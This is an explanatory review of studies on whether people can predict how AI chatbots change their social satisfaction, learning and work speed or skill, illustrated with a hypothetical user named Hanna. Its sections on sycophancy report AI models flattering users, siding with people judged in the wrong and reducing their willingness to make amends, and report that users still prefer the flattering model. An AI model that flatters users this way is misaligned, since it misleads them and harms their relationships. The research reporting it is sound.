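Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the AI raised people's standards. Participants felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral AI but only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. People with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social contact, and the gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect. However, someone who is getting on badly with friends will also feel less understood by them. This would link a smaller gap to lower satisfaction even if the AI hadn't changed anyone's standards.

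Satisfaction was not one of the trial's main outcomes, so this result needs replication. The people without an AI also filled in only the first and last surveys, so they did not answer the weekly questions about social contact. The trial therefore suggests that a sycophantic AI is worse for people's satisfaction than a neutral one, but not that it is worse than no AI.

People who used the sycophantic AI were also almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's, and this difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial. The researchers did not ask participants to predict these outcomes.

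The same researchers did collect forecasts in another experiment, but about people rather than AI. After one conversation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, 592 participants predicted how a talk about the same problem would go with a friend, relative or partner they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood than those who had used the neutral one (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

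Nobody checked these forecasts against real conversations. But because the researchers assigned the AI at random, the two groups' confidants should have been equally understanding on average. So at least one group's forecasts were probably wrong, unless talking to the AI changes how the later conversation goes. If Hanna decides after an evening with the chatbot that her sister wouldn't understand, she may never find out whether she was right.

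### Making up after an argument

Advice about an argument also affects the other person, who has no chance to give their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

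In the next experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. A sycophantic version treated the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and another version treated them as unreasonable and unacceptable. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to the other. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. Yet they rated the AI's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

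These results show the difference between an AI that takes the user's side and one that takes the other side, but not how much of that difference comes from flattery. For example, the critical version might make Hanna more willing to apologize than she was at the start, while the sycophantic version might not change her mind at all.

In a further experiment on 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues made the fairer comparison, between a sycophantic AI and a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. The experiment didn't measure willingness to apologize, so it doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues. But it suggests that a single flattering conversation may do less damage than their figures imply.

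Being less willing to apologize is not always bad, either. The 800 participants had described ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The experiment measured their intentions right after the chat and did not track whether anyone reconciled.

People don't seem to detect flattery from how objective an AI's answers sound. In the published version of the research, which had more than 2,400 participants, people judged flattering and non-flattering AI equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, says users know that AI models flatter them but don't realize that this is making them more self-centered. His claim is about users' ability to foresee the effect, but the experiments didn't ask them to predict how a conversation would affect them.

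Even an explicit warning may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a stronger version, which added that this had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing. Both warnings slightly reduced trust in the AI, but neither reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The warnings could still have changed how right people felt by a small amount, up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

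One possible explanation is that the warnings left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before. Another is that people accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. If Hanna reasons this way, she could correctly predict that the chatbot will flatter her but fail to predict that she'll be less willing to write to her flatmate.

### Choosing the flatterer

When people can compare different kinds of AI, many choose the flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions in random order, without labels, and pick the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave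 the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often cited its objectivity.

These participants had already tried all three versions, so a bad forecast of what each would be like can't explain their choice. They may have been mistaken about the later effects, but the researchers didn't ask about those. Each conversation also lasted only three turns, which is hardly enough to judge an adviser. And choosing whom to continue talking to is different from choosing whose advice to trust about a job.

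Ordinary assistants may already be about as flattering as most people want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a more recent model, under four sets of instructions. In one test, the model agreed with users' stated views 89.5% of the time when strongly sycophantic, 71.7% with no special instructions and 54.8% when told to put accuracy first. About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written.

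Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but their ratings of the two sycophantic versions didn't differ detectably from those of the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions either. The study had only about 50 people per version in each task, so it could have missed modest differences. People may also react differently to criticism of an email than to criticism of how they treated a friend.

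### Going back for more advice

People become more receptive to AI advice as they get used to it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship topics, such as setting boundaries, with an AI every day for five days. One group's AI remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long survey, and a third's had no personal information. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the AI, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice. Willingness rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session.

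Personalization made little difference to most outcomes. On the first day, people in both personalized groups were less willing to take the advice (effect sizes −0.35 and −0.41). This included the group whose AI had no earlier conversations to draw on, so the instructions to personalize may have affected how it gave advice. In the British trial, by contrast, giving the AI personal information increased the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who received personalized advice also had slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up than those who received impersonal advice, but no higher than the hobby group.

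After five days, people whose AI either had no personal information about them or remembered their conversations had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose AI used a survey profile showed no such decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI using a profile feels more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person. However, everyone in the study used an AI, so they can't be sure that using one caused the decline. They also didn't measure whether anyone's relationships had improved, or ask people to predict how the five days would change them.

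*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports a similar shift in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. The share of participants who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned to have personal conversations and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who could talk about anything, but barely changed among those assigned to impersonal topics.

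Fang and colleagues found no significant difference in loneliness between these groups, so the personal conversations made people keener on AI without a measurable social benefit. Growth in the number of people asking chatbots for advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice works. People may return because the advice helped them, or because the AI is pleasant to talk to and always available.

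Few of these studies compared AI with a human adviser. In the experiments with five-minute conversations, only people who had asked for an AI clearly preferred its support to a human stranger's, and the researchers didn't follow up on the problems participants had discussed. None of the longer trials had a comparison group take the same kind of problem to a friend or counselor. Hanna's realistic alternative is her sister, who may be a less patient listener than the chatbot, but may know the flatmate and can ring next week to ask how it went.

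## Can learners tell how much an AI tutor is teaching them?

Researchers can check learning more easily than loneliness because they can give a test, but learners often have to wait for one. When Hanna finishes an evening studying pharmacology with her chatbot, her exam is still weeks away, and she has only her own impression of how much she learned.

### Why learning is easy to misjudge

People tend to mistake ease for understanding. Students often judge how well they have stored something in memory by how readily it comes to mind now, although psychologists distinguish the two. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students may therefore rate an AI tutor highly for features that spare them useful effort, such as immediate answers and a smooth conversation.

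Students can misjudge how much they are learning, as a physics experiment from before chatbots shows. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned Harvard students to a polished lecture or to a class on the same material in which they worked on problems themselves. The students who worked on problems scored higher on a test afterwards but felt they had learned less.

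Effort doesn't always feel like failure, though. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people who received Socratic feedback on their mistakes, with questions leading them to the answer, rated their own learning 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who received only explanations. Reaching the right answer may make the effort feel worthwhile.

Learners can also mistake what they can do with help for what they can do alone. Suppose Hanna spends an evening practising dose calculations with a chatbot and gets 18 out of 20 right. Without it, she would have got 11 right at the start of the evening and 12 at the end. Her unaided score has risen by one, but the only score she sees is the 18.

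### A trial in a Turkish high school

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of performance among nearly a thousand students. They randomly assigned math classes to practice with a textbook and notes, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor that had the teachers' solutions and gave hints instead of answers. In each of four sessions, students reviewed a topic with their teacher, practiced, and then took an exam on very similar problems without help.

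| | Textbook and notes | Plain chatbot | Tutor with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores.

Practice scores predicted exam scores fairly well for students with a textbook. They overestimated exam scores by 15 points for students with the plain chatbot and by 33 points for students with the tutor. The tutor did no measurable harm, but it gave students the most misleading evidence of their ability.

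After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. According to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students with the plain chatbot gave themselves about the same ratings as students with a textbook, although they scored lower. Students with the tutor rated their exam performance higher than the textbook group rated its own, although the two groups scored the same.

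These differences in belief are less certain than the differences in scores. The margin of error for the plain-chatbot students' ratings of their own learning includes a drop about as large as the one in their scores. The tutor group's overestimate was also small, at roughly 0.13 standard deviations. The researchers asked for these ratings only afterwards, so the trial doesn't show what students would have predicted.

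The plain chatbot group was willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time than the textbook group in return for AI help, and the tutor group almost four more. That isn't necessarily a misjudgment, since help during an exam would raise a student's score even if it taught her nothing.

The plain chatbot seems to have harmed learning because students used it to avoid practicing. Many asked for the answer or pasted in the question. The chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, but its faulty reasoning doesn't explain the lower exam scores. Students trailed the textbook group by about as much on exam problems that matched practice problems the chatbot usually reasoned through correctly. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, so practice scores would probably be higher and even more misleading.

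Alp Sungu, one of the lead researchers, says he hadn't expected AI to harm learning either (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

### When AI does the practice

Adults learning a skill for work can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, mostly junior engineers who had never used Trio, as they learned this library of ready-made Python code. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant. All the participants completed two programming tasks and then took a quiz.

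The group with the assistant took about 23 minutes on the tasks and the other group took about 25, according to The Decoder, a difference that could be due to chance. The group with the assistant scored about half on the quiz, while the other group scored about two-thirds (d = 0.74). A trial this small can easily exaggerate an effect, but the assistant didn't save enough time to make up for a loss of that size.

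InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This suggests that programmers could protect their learning by asking for explanations, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more capable or curious ones may have asked more about concepts. Each pattern of use also included only a few people.

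*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested what happens when people lose AI help without warning. In the first experiment, 354 people solved 12 fraction problems, some with an assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems. Across all the paper's trials, with 1,222 participants, people who had used AI did about 0.42 standard deviations worse on their own, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

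Some of that drop may reflect lost motivation rather than lost learning, because people who had just lost their assistant also gave up more easily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial by Barcaui (2025) that this explanation fits less well. In a surprise test 45 days after studying, people who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than people who had studied in traditional ways.

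Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested whether people's performance with help overstates how well they later do alone. They had 124 adults solve logic puzzles that involved ordering six objects using five clues. Everyone worked alone at the start and end. During the 20 minutes in between, some participants had a button labeled as AI help that revealed the correct position of one object. The help was always correct and, despite the label, didn't come from an AI.

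The researchers randomly assigned people to have no button, a button that cost little to use, or a more expensive one. All three groups got faster:

- no button: 1.95 more correctly placed objects per minute
- expensive help: 1.66 more
- cheap help: 1.32 more

The gap between the first and last of these could easily be due to chance. At the end, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had received none. The randomized comparison gives some evidence that cheap help slowed learning, but not that it made people less accurate.

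The evidence that assisted performance is misleading comes from a different comparison, between people who asked for help and people who didn't. Wu and colleagues used everyone's performance in the middle phase to predict their performance at the end. The predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute, or about 6%, for people who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for the rest. People who asked may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how fast they learned.

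These predictions came from a statistical model, so they don't show what participants expected. But a learner who judges her ability by how well today's practice went is using much the same method.

People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. The time alone didn't necessarily cause the improvement, because determined people may both persist for longer and learn faster. How often people asked for help didn't predict how much they improved, after the researchers accounted for their initial ability.

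Evidence from ordinary courses has a similar problem. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who used a course chatbot more tended to score lower on the next exam. But among students with the same earlier exam score, those with less confidence in their abilities sent it more messages, so heavy use may partly be a sign that a student is struggling.

### When AI improves learning

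On average, AI has helped people learn in randomized experiments. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier studies and found an average gain in test scores of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. For comparison, they cite an average gain of 0.29 from structured human tutoring.

Their own experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot can help too. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

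Most of the students who used AI had it explain the topic instead of writing for them. About one in eleven used it only to do the work for them. Graders rated these students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. Only about half a dozen students were in this group, and they chose to use AI that way rather than being assigned to.

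Both groups also had the same time limit and spent almost all of it on the task. At home, a student could use AI to finish in ten minutes, and she might then learn less overall even if she learned more per minute.

Several tutors designed for teaching have produced larger gains than the average. An earlier version of the paper by Contractor and Reyes lists gains of 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations from teacher-guided classroom practice with a chatbot, and 0.34 from a tutor based on the course text. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class, and also felt more engaged with the tutor.

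How people use the same tool also matters. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI as a tutor, for example by having it withhold answers or requiring them to take notes. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the others, written guidance reduced how often students pasted in questions but didn't improve their exam scores.

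A tutor can do better than a plain chatbot without doing better than no AI. In the Turkish trial, one of the four successes, students with the tutor did only as well as those with a textbook.

### Guessing the effect on a test score

At the end of the experiment, the Middlebury students who had studied without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, about six and a half times the measured effect of 3.9 points. Students who had been free to use AI estimated its effect at 3.0 points.

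The second group may have been more accurate because they had studied one topic with AI and then taken a test and written an essay on it without AI, which showed them how little of the advantage remained. Few people who study with a chatbot get such direct feedback. General familiarity with AI doesn't explain the group's accuracy, because more than 80% of students at the college already used AI, so most of those who overestimated its effect were probably users too.

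The accuracy may also be partly luck. Many of these students guessed that AI had made no difference, and the measured effect happened to be small. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 8 points. Both groups also underestimated their scores, thinking they had got about 37% of the questions right when the average was 51%.

Students who had been free to use AI didn't feel any more knowledgeable than the others after the study period, even though they did better on the test that followed. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot, by contrast, seem not to have noticed that they had learned less.

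People can also be too pessimistic about learning with AI. In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), forecasters predicted that people who practiced writing cover letters with an AI tool would learn less than people who practiced without it. In fact, those who practiced with AI improved more, and were still 0.41 standard deviations ahead on a test a day later.

The forecasters may have been more pessimistic than the Middlebury students partly because they were predicting how other people would learn. Middlebury students who had studied without AI expected it to add 25.5 points to their own scores but only 14.2 to other students'. The tasks also differed, and a cover letter may seem like work that people would hand over to AI entirely.

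Satisfaction with a course isn't a reliable substitute for a test. Rojas et al. (2025) compared course sections with and without structured access to AI. Students with access rated the course higher but did no better on exams.

People who don't use AI can also be overconfident. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), a baseline group without the AI support that the others received rated their understanding of one task at 4.65 out of 5, but got the lowest grades in the study. A group using one of the AI study methods rated their understanding lowest, at 4.32, but scored a fairly high 2.36 out of 3. If Hanna reread her lecture notes instead of using her chatbot, she could still overestimate how much she knew.

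### Resolving to use AI less

How much Hanna learns will depend on how she uses the chatbot, so she has to predict that too. In September, she may intend to work out every dose herself and ask only for explanations. By November, if she has three assignments due in the same week, she may start asking for the answers.

*Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students at four American universities. Some described deciding not to use AI, returning to it when an assignment was due, and feeling ashamed afterwards. One said, "You slowly build up a version of your life that can't exist without it." Several compared their use to an addiction.

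Present bias could explain this pattern, since an answer helps immediately when a deadline is near, while the harm to learning comes later. But a student who would otherwise fail an assignment may be right to use AI, even if she had hoped not to. The students also said they felt their workloads left them no choice.

People who break a resolution may have expected to break it. One student said he knew he should try the work himself first, but added, "I'll be doing the same thing over and over again." He seems to have predicted his behavior quite well but been unable to change it. Hamilton and colleagues relied on students' own accounts and didn't record their predictions in advance, so we can't tell from the interviews how often students are surprised by their own use. We also can't tell from 19 volunteers how common the cycle is.

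The students' guilt may not be a good guide to how AI affected their learning. One felt bad even when he only wanted an example problem, which could well help him learn. Meanwhile, the Turkish students who used the plain chatbot showed little sign of noticing that they had learned less.

A tutor that gives hints instead of answers helps only while the student keeps using it. Hamilton and colleagues cite research in which students switched off optional safeguards as a deadline approached. If Hanna sets her chatbot to withhold answers, she'll be most tempted to change that setting the night before an assignment is due, and her forecast of what she'll learn by the end of term should allow for that.

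## Can workers tell what AI does to their speed and skill?

Workers can time themselves, whereas students may wait weeks for an exam to show what they have learned. Speed is also one of the few effects of AI that researchers have measured and compared with people's forecasts.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by researchers at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They chose real tasks from these projects, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246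 tasks.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the average results work out as follows:

- forecast before the task: 76 minutes with AI
- estimate after the trial: 80 minutes with AI
- measured time: 119 minutes with AI

The programmers predicted that AI would save 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it, so their forecast was off by 43 percentage points. After many hours of using the tools, they were still off by 39 points. The slowdown could plausibly have been between 2% and 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts their belief that AI saved them time. Experts in economics and machine learning did worse, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

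The programmers could tell which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. But they were wrong about how AI affected their speed, and they couldn't discover the error by finishing a task, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for replies and checked the results, and they were idle slightly more often. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

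### What changed with newer tools

The programmers in that trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a programming task largely on their own. Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small slowdown.

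If the 18% is right, the original forecast of a 24% saving, which was badly wrong when it was made, would have been nearly correct less than a year later. Someone who kept making that forecast would have become more accurate only because the tools had improved. METR's update gives only measured times for the second experiment and doesn't compare them with forecasts.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was expected to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

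Programmers' refusal to work without AI shows how much they value it, but not how much time it saves them. One programmer compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People take an Uber when they are tired as well as to save time, and programmers may likewise value AI partly because it saves them effort.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be sincere. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if she wouldn't have bothered to build it without AI, the gain in value is small.

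METR distrusts even the lower figures, partly because of its earlier trial. It looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and concluded that the two whose public work it could inspect had overstated their gains. Respondents predicted that their value multiplier would rise from 2 in March 2026 to 2.5 a year later. METR hopes to survey the same people again, but this would compare their forecasts with their own later estimates, which may be just as inflated.

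Records of people's work with AI can also overstate how much it speeds them up, because people choose which tasks to give it. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR estimated that seven of its staff did their AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster than they could have without AI. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain because of this selection.

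### Overestimating AI on simple tasks

People can misjudge AI's effect on their speed even when a task takes only a minute or two. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 tasks, such as explaining how to boil an egg or finding a spelling mistake. They asked 401 people to predict how long the tasks would take and had another 836 do them, either alone or with GPT-4o. Tasks done with GPT-4o took 57.8 seconds longer than predicted, whereas predictions for tasks done alone were accurate to within 3 seconds on average.

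The researchers used separate groups because people who had already thought about a task might do it faster, so the results concern only average forecasts. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, a larger study by the same team, 307 people ended up in both groups, so the separation was incomplete. Its results were similar:

| | Predicted seconds | Actual seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
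| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 | 7.5 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. GPT-4o took only about 3 seconds to reply in the first study. People spent most of the time writing prompts and dealing with the answers, so a faster model would hardly have helped. When they imagined using AI, they may have pictured the answer appearing and forgotten they would have to type the question.

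In the first study, forecasters who imagined getting help from a highly intelligent person expected to save only 17 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for those who imagined using AI. The researchers conclude that the illusion is specific to AI. However, nobody did the tasks with a human helper, so the experiments show that people expect less from human help, but not that they predict its effect accurately.

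AI did make the tasks feel easier. In the larger study, average effort on a seven-point scale was 2.36 for people working alone and 1.74 for people with AI. Forecasters had expected a somewhat bigger difference, mainly because they overestimated the effort of working alone. Someone who uses AI to save effort may therefore be getting much of what she wants, even if she's wrong about how much time it saves.

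These participants had to send the AI at least one prompt, even though most people could add 27 and 56 without its help. But people often use AI for such tasks even when they don't have to. In another experiment from the larger study, participants used it for 38% of the easier tasks, although only 20% of the choices in a separate group had favored AI. But the chatbot was right below the answer box, and some participants tried it out of curiosity.

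Using AI didn't correct the illusion either. The researchers randomly assigned some people to do two tasks with AI and others to do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two more. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also slightly less likely to agree that working alone was faster. The Middlebury students who had studied with AI judged its effect well, but they had taken a test without it, whereas the participants in this experiment never saw a timer.

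### Testing doctors without their tools

Deskilling means losing an ability one already had, which is different from never acquiring it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) separates both from "mis-skilling", in which people learn bad judgment from a tool's mistakes.

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One purpose is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find an adenoma in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers, so hospitals measure skill by this share, called the adenoma detection rate. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen.

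Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared roughly three months before the tool's introduction with three months after it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

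| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the clinics introduced it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, afterwards | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. It still fell after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, and the number found per examination didn't change.

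The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, so something else could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening program in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

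The detection rate in examinations with AI gives some support to these other explanations. In earlier randomized trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points on average. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or healthier patients would have lowered detection rates both with and without AI, but so would a general loss of attention among doctors who had come to rely on the tool.

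The researchers did not ask doctors to forecast any change in their skill. They were surprised by the result, and told The Hospitalist they had thought there might be a small effect and had assumed experienced doctors would be less affected.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and was 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after AI was no better than their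 rate before it.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI makes doctors less watchful on days when it is off, they may recover once they know it's gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian measure left out growths under 5 millimeters, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

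Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after their hospital introduced it. But the doctors' growing experience over those years could have hidden a loss of skill. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

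### Why workers may not notice a lost skill

A worker who suspects that AI is slowing her down can check by timing a few tasks. A lost skill is harder to detect, because the tool makes up for it whenever she works. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, raise the possibility that AI erodes people's skills without their noticing.

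Suppose Hanna, a qualified nurse, catches 90 out of every 100 prescription errors. Her hospital introduces a tool that catches half of the errors she misses, so together they catch 95. Over the next few years she checks less carefully, until she catches only 80 on her own. The tool catches half of the other 20, which brings the total to 90, the same as before the tool was introduced. She has no reason to think anything is wrong until the tool goes down and 20 of every 100 errors get through.

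Even then, she might not notice, because a missed error often has no immediate consequences. The same is true of colonoscopy. In the later period, the Polish doctors did an average of about 34 examinations each without AI. A typical doctor would have found adenomas in nearly 10 of those patients at the old detection rate, and in 7 or 8 at the new one. No doctor could distinguish a difference of two patients in three months from chance. The researchers could detect the drop only by combining the results of all 19 doctors.

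The programmers who no longer want to work without AI may have lost some skill too, but METR's experiments can't show whether they have. People who avoid working without a tool also miss chances to find out whether their skills have declined.

### When losing a skill is a fair trade

Losing a skill doesn't necessarily make someone worse at her job. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the work. A doctor who trusts the tool to mark growths might concentrate on showing it the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilot. They consider it unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or wrong. In a reply to the letters, three of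 the Polish study's researchers note that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills, and describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

Whether the trade is fair depends partly on how often people have to work without the tool. Let G be the improvement when the tool is on, L the loss when it is off, and p the share of the work done without it. On average, results improve if

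(1 − p) × G > p × L

Suppose a doctor's detection rate rises by 3 percentage points when she uses a tool, but her rate without it has fallen by 6 points. Patients benefit on average as long as the tool is off for less than a third of examinations. In the Polish clinics, it was off for almost half of examinations because the clinics were taking part in a trial.

Both G and L have to be measured against the doctor's original ability. In the later period, the Polish doctors did better with AI than without it, but even with it they did no better than they had before AI was introduced. A hospital that started keeping records only after introducing AI could make only the first comparison, which makes the tool look useful.

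The average also gives every failure the same weight. If a colonoscopy tool breaks down, the clinic can often postpone the examination, but a nurse working out a dose in an emergency can't wait. Losing a skill also matters more when the tool makes mistakes. People lose little by forgetting long division because calculators are almost never wrong, but if an AI sometimes gives wrong answers, the skill it replaces may be the one needed to catch them. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (2026) warns that workers whose skills have deteriorated may be unprepared to step in when AI fails.

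How quickly the skill comes back also matters. If the Polish doctors had only become less watchful, a few weeks without AI might restore their old detection rate. Relearning a skill that has faded over ten years could take much longer, and by then there may be fewer colleagues who can teach it.

A trade can also be fair for an employer and bad for a worker. If Hanna's hospital has a reliable tool and a good backup, it may not matter there that she can no longer calculate doses confidently, but it would matter to her if she applied for a job at a clinic without such a tool.

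## What helps people make better forecasts?

Hanna can do more than imagine how the chatbot will change her. Before she subscribes, she can ask people who already use it. Later, she can take a break from it, test herself without it or limit how much she uses it.

### Asking people who have tried it

Other people's experiences can help people predict their own. In a 2009 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, 33 female students each had a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it after seeing either the man's profile and photo or only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Seeing the other woman's rating halved the error in their predictions, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Yet 75% of the women thought the profile and photo were the better guide.

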